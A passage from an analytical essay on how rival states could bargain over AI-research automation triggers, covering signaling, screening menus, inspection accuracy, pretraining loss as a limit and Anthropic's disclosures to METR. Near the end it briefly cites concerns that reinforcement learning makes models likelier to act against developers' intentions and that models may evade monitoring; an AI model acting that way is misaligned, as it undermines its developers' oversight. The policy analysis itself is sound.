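4. Only a rival at 10 has nothing to gain, so A can take silence to mean 10.

The prediction holds if the information is verifiable and the party holding it loses almost nothing by disclosing it, as Montero and Sheth (2019) explain in *Naivety about hidden information*. A must also be suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news. The first two conditions would be very hard to meet in talks about AI research.

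Proving its capability might hurt B by exposing methods that A could copy. If this lowers B's payoff by 0.08, rivals at 30 and 40 still gain by coming forward. A rival at 20 would gain only 0.05 before subtracting that loss, so it keeps quiet, and A cannot tell it from a rival at 10. If the loss is 0.12, only a rival at 40 comes forward.

B may also have no evidence to show, perhaps because its laboratories never kept the necessary logs. Suppose that at each level there is an even chance that B has no usable evidence, and that presenting evidence does nothing except reveal B's level. Rivals at 30 and 40 percent who have evidence present it, while those at 10 and 20 percent stay silent, and A cannot tell them apart from rivals who have none. A should then estimate a silent rival's level at about 22 percent, which is higher than the true level of the rivals who withhold evidence.

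The argument also requires A to know whether B wants to look stronger or weaker than it is. If B wants to look weak, the rival at 10 would be the first to come forward, but it cannot prove its weakness, so the unravelling never starts. If B might have reasons to lie in either direction, A cannot tell whether B is staying silent to hide strength or weakness.

### Strong models and AI-produced proofs

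A laboratory can release a strong model only if it has one, so a release is good evidence of the model's strength. It is much weaker evidence that the laboratory has automated its research, because a large team of people could have built the same model with little help from AI. A laboratory can also train a model partly on the answers of a competitor's model, in which case the new model's quality reflects the competitor's abilities more than the laboratory's own. A bluffer that is behind on automation but has talented staff could therefore make an impressive release almost as easily as an honest laboratory. Publishing the weights would give away the bluffer's work, but an honest laboratory that published its weights would also give its work away.

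If a laboratory announces that its AI system has proved a difficult theorem, and the proof is in a form that a computer can check, nobody needs to trust the laboratory about whether the proof is correct. But the proof does not show who found it. A bluffer could hire mathematicians, credit their work to its AI and hope that they stay quiet. This is hardly an option for a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, since the bluffer would have to find somebody who could solve it. A solution to such a problem is therefore convincing evidence that the laboratory has a very capable system, or access to someone else's.

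The proof still leaves out most of what A needs to know. The laboratory chose the problem and may have reported only the one success among hundreds of attempts. Proving theorems also takes different skills from deciding which experiments to run or keeping a large training run going. A could learn more by choosing the tasks itself, drawing them from everyday AI research, and limiting the number of people in the room. Even then, A would learn what B's systems can do, which is only part of what it needs to know if the trigger counts work done.

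### Anthropic's delay

The most discussed signal of restraint so far came from a company. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

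Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and that this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei was counting the time lost on one training run, whereas the forecasters estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive if the rest of Anthropic's research continued.

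A company bluffing about restraint while racing as hard as before would lose very little by giving up two or three days. It would also lose some sales if its next model came out later, but the benefits of a reputation for responsibility would offset that loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Investors did not seem to mind either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article about the announcement, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is poor evidence of the long-run cost, but it gives no sign that the signal was expensive.

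Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is reasonable, and because exposure would badly embarrass Anthropic, the announcement ties its hands a little. But the threat of exposure deters an outright lie better than it deters a company from presenting a gap it would have had anyway as a sacrifice.

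Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. This would hurt a racing company more. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept this up as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Quek's terms, the waiting period is an instalment cost, which Anthropic can stop incurring at any time by ending the experiment.

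Sceptics had already pointed to larger sacrifices that Anthropic was not making. In September, after an earlier essay by Amodei on slowing down, Karpf (2026) remarked in "Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?" that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's share offering. That month Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The delay in November was one company's decision, and outsiders still could not verify it.

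A signal is informative only to the extent that a dishonest company would have acted differently, and this one was easy enough for either an honest or a dishonest company to send. That doesn't mean Anthropic is insincere. An honest company might well have done the same, and the reasons Anthropic gave are sensible.

One company's restraint reveals little about the United States as a whole. A demonstration shows rivals that at least one laboratory in the country has a capability, but when a company holds back, they learn nothing about the other laboratories, and a country's progress depends mostly on its fastest one. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, but that Washington and Beijing did not take it up. Officials in Beijing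 would also have noticed that the November essay, as Mowshowitz describes it, asks for three bills to slow or restrain China. To them, better security for Anthropic's weights looks like a way to protect an American lead.

A signal of American restraint would have to come from the government or cover every leading American laboratory. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". Each week of such a pause would delay a government that meant to race by about a week, so a long pause would be hard to fake. China would still need a way to verify that the laboratories had stopped.

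## Offering a choice of terms that makes states reveal their position

A government could offer its rival a choice of terms, designed so that each type of rival prefers a different option and reveals its type by choosing. Economists call this screening. It lets the government act without waiting for the rival to send a convincing signal, which may take a long time.

### What a menu needs

Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) is the classic paper on screening. In a simplified version, an insurer cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones. It lets drivers choose between full cover and a policy that is $100 cheaper but makes them pay the first $1,000 of any claim. A careful driver with a 5 percent chance of crashing expects to pay $50 towards claims, so he takes the discount. A reckless driver with a 20 percent chance expects to pay $200, so he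 keeps full cover.

The insurance menu works because the two kinds of driver value one of its terms differently. If only the price varied, everybody would choose the cheapest policy. If A offered B only a choice of shares, both types of B would likewise pick the larger one. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, model states whose type affects what they would get from a war but not how much they value a settlement. To tell the types apart, A therefore has to add another term, such as an obligation that hurts one type more or a risk that the talks will fail.

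### A trigger menu

Offering a choice of trigger levels can make a state reveal its position. Suppose A offers either the 50 percent trigger without inspection or an 80 percent trigger with intrusive inspection. The higher trigger leaves less room for error, so A would want inspectors with it.

The low trigger would bind a close rival within months, lowering its payoff by 0.30. It would take about two years to bind a rival that is behind, so it lowers that rival's payoff by only 0.05. Inspection lowers either type's payoff by 0.15, and for simplicity the high trigger itself lowers neither. All these numbers are illustrative.

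| Type of rival | Cost of low trigger, no inspection | Cost of high trigger, inspection | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.30 | 0.15 | High trigger |
| Behind | 0.05 | 0.15 | Low trigger |

The two types choose differently as long as the burden of inspection is between 0.05 and 0.30. Both prefer the low trigger if the burden is above that range and the high trigger if it is below, so A could stop the menu from separating them by making inspection too light.

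A has to make concessions to sort the two types of rival. A race is worth 0.4 to a close rival, so A must offer it a share of 0.55 to leave it with at least 0.4 after the burden of inspection. A rival that is behind could also end up with 0.4 by taking that package, so A has to offer a share of 0.45 with the low trigger to make it equally attractive. This is 0.10 less than A would give up if it inspected both types, but far more than the 0.1 it would concede if it already knew that B was behind.

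Inspection seems likely to hurt a close rival more than one that is behind, because a close rival has more secrets for inspectors to see. If inspection lowered a close rival's payoff by 0.25, A would have to raise that rival's share to 0.65, and a rival that is behind would then need a share of 0.55 to choose honestly. A could concede less if inspection did more harm to the rival that is behind.

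### What happens after the choice

B's choice tells A which type it is facing, and A may use that knowledge later. If B is a close rival, it is 0.15 better off choosing the high trigger than the low one. But if A would respond with a crash programme or sabotage that left B more than 0.15 worse off, B would choose the low trigger instead. Both types would then make the same choice, and A could not tell which it was facing.

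A rival that is behind has a margin of only 0.10. If it expects A to reopen the treaty and demand harsher terms once it reveals its weakness, it may prefer to accept inspectors, unless the inspectors would discover its position anyway.

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect, a term that comes from the way central planners treated factories. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) describes firms that produce less than they could because a good result this year would bring a more demanding target next year. The same effect is central to Tirole and Laffont's (1988) model, in which one party revises the other's contract after seeing how the other party has performed.

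The effect is stronger between enemies. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government that makes repeated offers to a rebel group without knowing whether it can defeat the group. Suppose fighting is worth 1 per period to any rebels who survive. A strong group always survives, a weak one survives each period with a probability of 90 percent, and both value the next period at 90 percent of the present one. A weak group that accepts an offer reveals that it is weak, and the government then cuts its terms to the least the group would take. With these numbers, the government would have to offer about 4.4 in the first period for a weak group to accept. But a strong group would accept anything above 1 and then go back to fighting, so no offer separates the two.

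If the government could promise never to change its terms, an offer of 0.91 per period would be enough to reveal which type of group it faces, because a weak group would accept and a strong group would refuse. A state that offers a trigger menu should therefore find a way to bind itself, perhaps by fixing the terms for several years and making the treaty hard to reopen. This conflicts with Aarne and Petrie's argument that states should monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds that decide which chips an agreement covers. The treaty might let the parties update technical definitions but not side payments or the trigger level, although changing a definition can sometimes have the same effect as changing the level.

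The ratchet effect can prevent learning altogether. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* models a firm that can offer a worker only short-term contracts. If both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm in the model offers every type of worker the same contract and never learns which type it hired.

Acharya and Ortner (2017) show in *Progressive Learning* that changing conditions can loosen this. In their two-period example, only the worker knows whether they would accept a low wage or need a high one. In a productive period, the employer pays enough to attract either type, so a worker who would have accepted less gains by having kept that secret. In an unproductive period, the employer offers only the low wage, and the secret is worthless. Such a worker will therefore reveal the truth only when the current period is unproductive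 and the next is not too likely to be productive. If the second period matters one and a half times as much as the first, the chance of it being productive must be at most two thirds. By analogy, B should be more willing to reveal its position when it expects little benefit from hiding it, for example because A's intelligence services will soon find out.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, found a substantial ratchet effect among workers in laboratory experiments, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it. Two rival states lack this remedy, because B can bargain over its trigger only with A.

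### Planning for the talks to fail

A could attach a risk to the better terms instead of varying the trigger. Suppose a rival that says it is behind settles at x = 0.7 and keeps 0.3. If the rival says it is close, A offers x = 0.6 with probability two thirds, which leaves the rival 0.4. With probability one third, the talks end and the race goes on.

- A rival that is behind gets 0.3 by telling the truth. If it claims to be close, it expects ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.1, which is also 0.3.
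- A close rival gets 0.4 by telling the truth, whether or not the talks end. If it claims to be behind, A offers it 0.3, so it refuses and gets 0.4 from the race.

Neither type gains by lying. At q = 0.8, a plain demand for 0.9 leads to a race 20 percent of the time. Under this scheme, a race happens only if B is close, and then only one time in three, so the overall chance is about 6.7 percent (0.2 × ⅓).

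Some risk is unavoidable here because q exceeds the two-thirds limit that follows from Fey and Ramsay's work. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) reaches a similar result for contracts between two parties unsure of each other's strength.

A could also choose a scheme between these two. The more it demands from a rival that admits to being behind, the more often it has to break off talks with a rival that claims to be close.

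| Terms for a rival that says it is behind (x) | Chance that talks end if B says it is close | Overall risk of a race at q = 0.8 | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 6.7% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 13.3% | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |

A would choose the plain demand in the last row. Fey and Kenkel prove that a state without the secret can do no better under any bargaining procedure than with its best take-it-or-leave-it offer. Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, finds the same when a state may attach a separate risk of war to each set of terms. The safer scheme leaves A 0.13 worse off, so A would need compensation or pressure from somebody else to adopt it.

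A would also be tempted to abandon the scheme halfway through. Once B has said it is close and chance has ended the talks, A believes B and would want to resume them, because a deal at 0.6 is better than a race worth 0.4. A rival that is behind would foresee this and claim to be close, so the scheme would fail. Something outside A's control therefore has to end the talks. A legislature that often rejected generous treaties might do this by accident, but no negotiator could set its odds of rejection at one in three.

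A mediator might get states to reveal their position. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) describes a mediator who plans for some conflict so that weak parties do not pretend to be strong. This mediator cannot enforce a settlement but does as well as an arbitrator who can, partly because mediators need not pass on everything they hear.

In the running example, if B is behind, a mediator could propose x = 0.6 with a probability of 40 percent and x = 0.7 otherwise. If B is close, the mediator would propose 0.6 with a probability of 80 percent and break off the talks otherwise. A cannot tell from a proposal of 0.6 which type it faces. It puts the chance that B is behind at two thirds, which makes racing worth exactly 0.6, so it has no reason to refuse. The overall risk of a race falls to 4 percent. But A's expected payoff is only 0.64, the same as from racing without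 talks, and the mediator must still be willing to end the talks and not return.

People may not follow such a scheme closely enough for it to work. When people played the game from Hörner and colleagues' model in an experiment, they were more honest with the mediator than with each other, but they reached peaceful outcomes no more often than without one. Small departures from complete honesty were enough to cancel the benefit of mediation.

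The risk changes if B can set the terms. Leventoğlu shows that a strong state that sets the terms may prove its strength by making a demand that its opponent sometimes refuses. In the running example, a rival that is behind would propose x = 0.7 and a close rival would propose x = 0.4. A would have to refuse the second proposal 60 percent of the time to stop a rival that is behind from copying it. At q = 0.8, the overall risk is 12 percent. A does not regret refusing, because a race against a close rival is also worth 0.4 to it, but B regrets the refusal and would want to improve its offer.

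### Waiting as a test

Delay can also reveal a state's position, if the rival with more to gain from a deal is in more of a hurry. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* quotes a 1969 news report about an American and a North Korean general who sat facing each other in silence for four and a half hours. In the paper's model of a buyer and a seller, traders who expect large gains lose more by waiting, so they make an offer sooner. Waiting longer convinces the other side that a trader has little to gain from a deal, and the two then agree after at most two offers.

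A could offer B a choice between x = 0.7 today and x = 0.55 later. Suppose the benefits of a deal are spread evenly over the next two years, so each month of delay loses one twenty-fourth of them. Compared with racing, a rival that is behind gains 0.2 by signing today and 0.35, minus the losses from delay, by signing later. It will sign today only if the delay destroys at least 43 percent of the benefits, which means a delay of more than ten months. But in the running example, a close rival reaches 50 percent automation in four months, so it would pass the trigger long before waiting could show that it was close.

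Cramton's traders also have fixed values, whereas B's capability changes while it waits. If a rival that is behind expects to catch up during the talks, delay may do it little harm or even help it, so its patience would not be a sign of strength. Delay may also reveal less if A can leave the talks and race harder. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, finds that if a seller can give up and sell elsewhere, buyers are less able to show by delay how little they value the good.

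Fey and Kenkel doubt that states in a crisis would use delay at all. In their model, a state that is going to fight does best to fight immediately, so weak types settle at once and strong types go to war at once. But an AI race continues while the governments talk, so it is closer to models in which states bargain during a war and learn from the fighting.

In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003), states learn from each other's offers, which they can manipulate, and from battle results, which they cannot. Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in one of the paper's results, about a delay just long enough to reveal what a state is hiding. Robert Powell's model, as Fearon describes it, suggests that wars over hidden strength should be short if states can make offers quickly. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) finds instead that these wars can last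 a long time even when offers are frequent.

Fearon's model of rebels helps explain why. When its offers cannot reveal whether a group is weak or strong, the government fights without making a serious offer until the group's survival convinces it that the group is strong. Suppose a weak group would last five years on average. A government that starts out 80 percent sure the group is weak, and would make a good offer once it was only 50 percent sure, fights for up to seven years before making that offer.

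A government could learn about its rival from an AI race in the same way, by watching whether the rival keeps up. But the rival decides which models to release, so it can manipulate what the government sees more easily than it could manipulate the result of a battle. And if the race ends in a decisive lead or a catastrophe, the government could learn what its rival can do only when it is too late to bargain.

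### Staged triggers

The most practical menu may be a treaty with several thresholds. A state would have to stop when its AI systems did 50 percent of its research, unless it admitted inspectors, in which case it could continue to 80 percent. These are the same options as in the trigger menu, but each state would choose only on reaching 50 percent. B could therefore sign without revealing its position, and A would have less to exploit during the talks. But A would learn nothing at the start and would depend on B to report honestly when B reached the threshold.

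Dividing a disclosure into stages does not by itself remove the ratchet effect. If B would lose 0.20 by being identified as close, it will not disclose for a benefit of 0.15. Three equal stages would divide the loss into parts of about 0.07 and the benefit into parts of 0.05, so B would refuse each one. Stages help if A can do less harm with partial information, or if A's restraint after one disclosure makes B less afraid of the next.

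Stages can also test whether a state intends to keep its word. Acharya and Ortner cite work by the economist Joel Watson in which partners start small and raise the stakes gradually, which screens out bad partners. The increases have to be small, because a cheat may otherwise wait for a larger gain. If it could gain 0.05 by breaking the treaty now or 0.40 by breaking it at the last stage, it would wait unless it thought the chance of reaching that stage was below one in eight. If each stage had an 80 percent chance of leading to the next, the gain from cheating could grow by at most a quarter per stage without making it worthwhile to wait. Going from 0.05 to 0.40 would then take ten increases, and there would be no time for them with a close rival four months from the trigger.

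### How much of this anyone has tested

There seems to be no published experiment or historical study that tests whether one state can learn another's position by offering it a menu of terms. Economists have tested menus on buyers and sellers. *Contracting Environments and Efficiency in Markets with Hidden Information*, a 2025 market experiment, cites an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2015) on whether sellers offer menus of contracts to distinguish between types of buyer. Such buyers do not have to fear that the seller will use what their choice reveals to attack them.

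The closest evidence from real crises concerns ultimatums, which give the other side no choice of terms. Earlier scholars expected ultimatums to be especially likely to end in war because they are inflexible. Fey and Kenkel found that crises with an ultimatum escalated to war slightly less often, though the difference could have been due to chance. They think this fits their theory, in which a state gets the same result from an ultimatum as from any other procedure that is best for it. This is weak support because many other theories would also predict no difference, and it doesn't show whether offering a menu would have changed the outcome.

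## Deciding how much to verify and how much to disclose

A government that doubts its rival's claims can also check them. But no check on AI research will be perfect, and every check exposes something the rival would rather keep private. Negotiators therefore need to work out how accurate a check must be to change anyone's behaviour, and how much a check that accurate would reveal.

### How many bluffs a test must catch

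Suppose again that A and B split the gains from any deal evenly. If B is behind, it gets 0.2 by admitting this and 0.5 by convincing A that it is close. If a test exposes the bluff, A ends the talks and B gets 0.1 from the race. Let s be the share of bluffs that the test catches. Bluffing then gets B 0.1s + 0.5(1 − s) on average, or 0.5 − 0.4s. Honesty gets it 0.2, so the test deters bluffing only if it catches at least 75 percent of bluffs.

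The figure depends heavily on what happens to a rival that A catches.

| What a caught bluffer gets | Share of bluffs the test must catch |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% |
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 100% |

A could easily end up in the last row. Once it has caught a bluff, it would rather settle at x = 0.8 than race for 0.7. A rival that expected this would get 0.2 whether it confessed or A caught it, so it would lose nothing by bluffing. A therefore has to commit to a penalty before the test takes place. If other countries promised to impose sanctions on a state that failed the test, a less accurate test would be enough.

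A test will also sometimes flag an honest rival as bluffing. Suppose it catches 80 percent of bluffs and wrongly flags 10 percent of rivals that truthfully claim to be close, and that B is as likely to be behind as close. If every rival that was behind bluffed, eight alarms in nine would be genuine. But a test that catches 80 percent of bluffs is good enough to deter bluffing. If no rival bluffs, only close rivals claim to be close, and every alarm is false.

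When the alarm sounds, A knows that it is probably facing an honest rival and that ending the talks would leave it with 0.4 from a race instead of 0.5 from a deal, so it is tempted to ignore the alarm. But if B expects A to ignore alarms, bluffing becomes safe again.

Game theorists who study inspections usually find that both sides in such a contest end up randomizing. If A can only end the talks or accept the claim, it acts on about 94 percent of alarms in this example, and about 6 percent of rivals that are behind still bluff. Two alarms in three are then false, and at that rate A does equally well by acting on an alarm or ignoring it.

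A could instead commit to acting on every alarm. Half of all rivals are close and the test wrongly flags a tenth of those, so the chance of a race would be 5 percent, compared with 50 percent if A makes a tough final offer. A's expected payoff would be almost the same, at 0.645 with the test and 0.65 with the tough offer.

Answering an alarm with a second test would be better still. Suppose each test catches 90 percent of bluffs and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest rivals, and A ends the talks only if B fails both. If the tests make independent mistakes, together they catch 81 percent of bluffs and flag only 1 percent of honest rivals. Two versions of the same test would not make independent mistakes. If the first gives a wrong result because a laboratory organises its work unusually, the second probably will too.

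### Finding what a state hides

A state that understates its capability can hand over a weak model, so inspectors have to find the strong one.

Suppose B has signed a treaty and its AI systems have passed the 50 percent trigger. Reporting this honestly is worth 0.5 to B. Continuing in secret is worth 0.6 if A doesn't find out, but if A does, the treaty collapses and B gets 0.4 from the race. B will therefore report honestly if inspectors would catch it at least half the time. That detection rate is lower than 75 percent, but it is harder to achieve.

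Inspectors must visit the right site and recognise what they see there. If B hides work at one of its 20 data centres and inspectors visit five, they have a 20 percent chance of catching it, assuming they recognise hidden work 80 percent of the time when they see it. To get above 50 percent, they must visit 13. But if each visit to an innocent site has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, 13 such visits have a 49 percent chance of raising at least one.

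Repeated visits raise the chance of detection, but slowly. Visiting five randomly chosen sites every three months would give a 59 percent chance of finding hidden research within a year, and by then the research might already have decided the race.

A search that finds nothing also doesn't rule out concealment. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is hiding something, and a search that would find it 60 percent of the time turns up nothing, A should still put the chance at about 9 percent. More searches that find nothing would lower it further, but each one lets inspectors see more of B's laboratories.

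### What openness costs

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is wasteful, as war is, because two states could agree to stay equally strong with fewer weapons. They need monitoring to be sure neither cheats, but monitoring also shows each side where the other is vulnerable. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency would reveal cheating and still leave both states secure. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the problem in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

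Iraq shows why a state with little to hide might still keep inspectors out. It destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Inspectors who could search any building could also learn how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

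The running example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose B is close, and a deal at x = 0.5 includes inspections that would show A how to sabotage B's data centres. If this raises A's chance of winning a race by v, breaking the treaty is worth 0.5 + v − 0.1 to A, so A keeps the treaty only if v is at most 0.1. Inspectors must also catch at least half of all cheating, as before. If each 10 percentage points of detection add 0.015 to v, 50 percent detection raises v to 0.075, and the treaty holds. If each 10 points add 0.025, v reaches 0.125. Inspections good enough to stop B from cheating would then tempt A to attack, so no amount of inspection would work.

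This problem differs from the fixed burden of inspection in the earlier examples. A could compensate B for that burden with better terms, but here better terms for B would make the problem worse, because A would have less to lose by breaking the treaty. A way of checking that reveals less about everything else helps. For example, an inspector who learns only how much computing power a site used is much less dangerous than one who walks through the site.

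### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Disclosure also affects how recklessly states behave if the talks fail. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. The model has four main assumptions:

- Each state has a research capability, which chance draws independently from the same range.
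- Each state chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. This is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins, but every unit of safety takes a unit off its performance in the race.
- The state with the better performance is more likely to win. A number called decisiveness, m, determines how much more likely. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20.
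- Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth something in between, or nothing if the two are bitter enemies.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. When both capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On average, the race is less dangerous when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high.

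The exception is clearest when two bitter enemies know that they are equally capable. The model's equations then give each a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. At m = 2 they take every precaution. At m = 4 the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and at m = 20 it is 90 percent. If one were ahead by a unit of capability, the risk at m = 20 would be only about 14 percent, because the leader could be careful without falling behind.

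Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state may rush to beat a rival that is making little progress. The paper gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which put development ahead of safety partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got.

If a small lead would be decisive, failed talks are more dangerous when a close rival has proved its capability before the terms are settled. It would be safer for states negotiating a trigger to agree on what each possible result will mean before they disclose their capabilities. The model can't be used to estimate how much this would help, because it doesn't include a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares, since the winner may gain a sudden and very large advantage. They also hold each state's capability fixed, whereas a rival in an AI race may use what it learns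 to catch up.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

AI companies have begun to argue about which of their internal figures could support a shared limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026, by OpenAI's chief scientist, discloses the company's record of pretraining loss and proposes it as a measure that developers could compare. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) after the first stage of training. It can also be expressed as perplexity. A loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms, is a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

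Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He suggests that developers commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Each limit is therefore a trigger with a condition for lifting it. He proposed this for companies, but two states could adopt the same form.

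Different companies' loss figures are not yet comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with a loss of 1 each, and an equally good model divides it into 130, the second has a loss of about 0.77 per token and looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Each company also uses its own test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

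The larger problem is that loss does not reflect training done after pretraining. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

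OpenAI's own record supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at a fixed loss, open-weight models have gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading laboratories, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

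Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can manipulate the measure. A company could change its training method to worsen a model's loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing one, because it would assign that text zero probability. Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one might pass as an ordinary change of method.

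Loss therefore has the same weakness as a demonstration. A low loss is hard to fake if the testers choose text the model has never seen, so the test is a good way to expose a state that overstates its capability. But a state that wants to delay its obligations would fake a high loss, which is easy to do. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data and perhaps retrain the model, and no state would readily give a rival that access.

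The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would also track how capable models are once all training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but each adds false alarms.

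Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended, or a rival stole the methods, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once. In a treaty between states, this would raise the reward for breaking out and make the commitment problem worse.

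### What Anthropic published and what METR saw

Anthropic has published more about its own acceleration than most developers, but even honest disclosures like these need a lot of interpretation. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

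Anthropic had also surveyed its staff. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic's August report illustrates a different problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in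 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader would probably not have guessed that the estimate was so close to the threshold. A treaty should require each state to report its estimate and the range of error, as well as which side of the threshold it believes it is on.

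METR's main assessment appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

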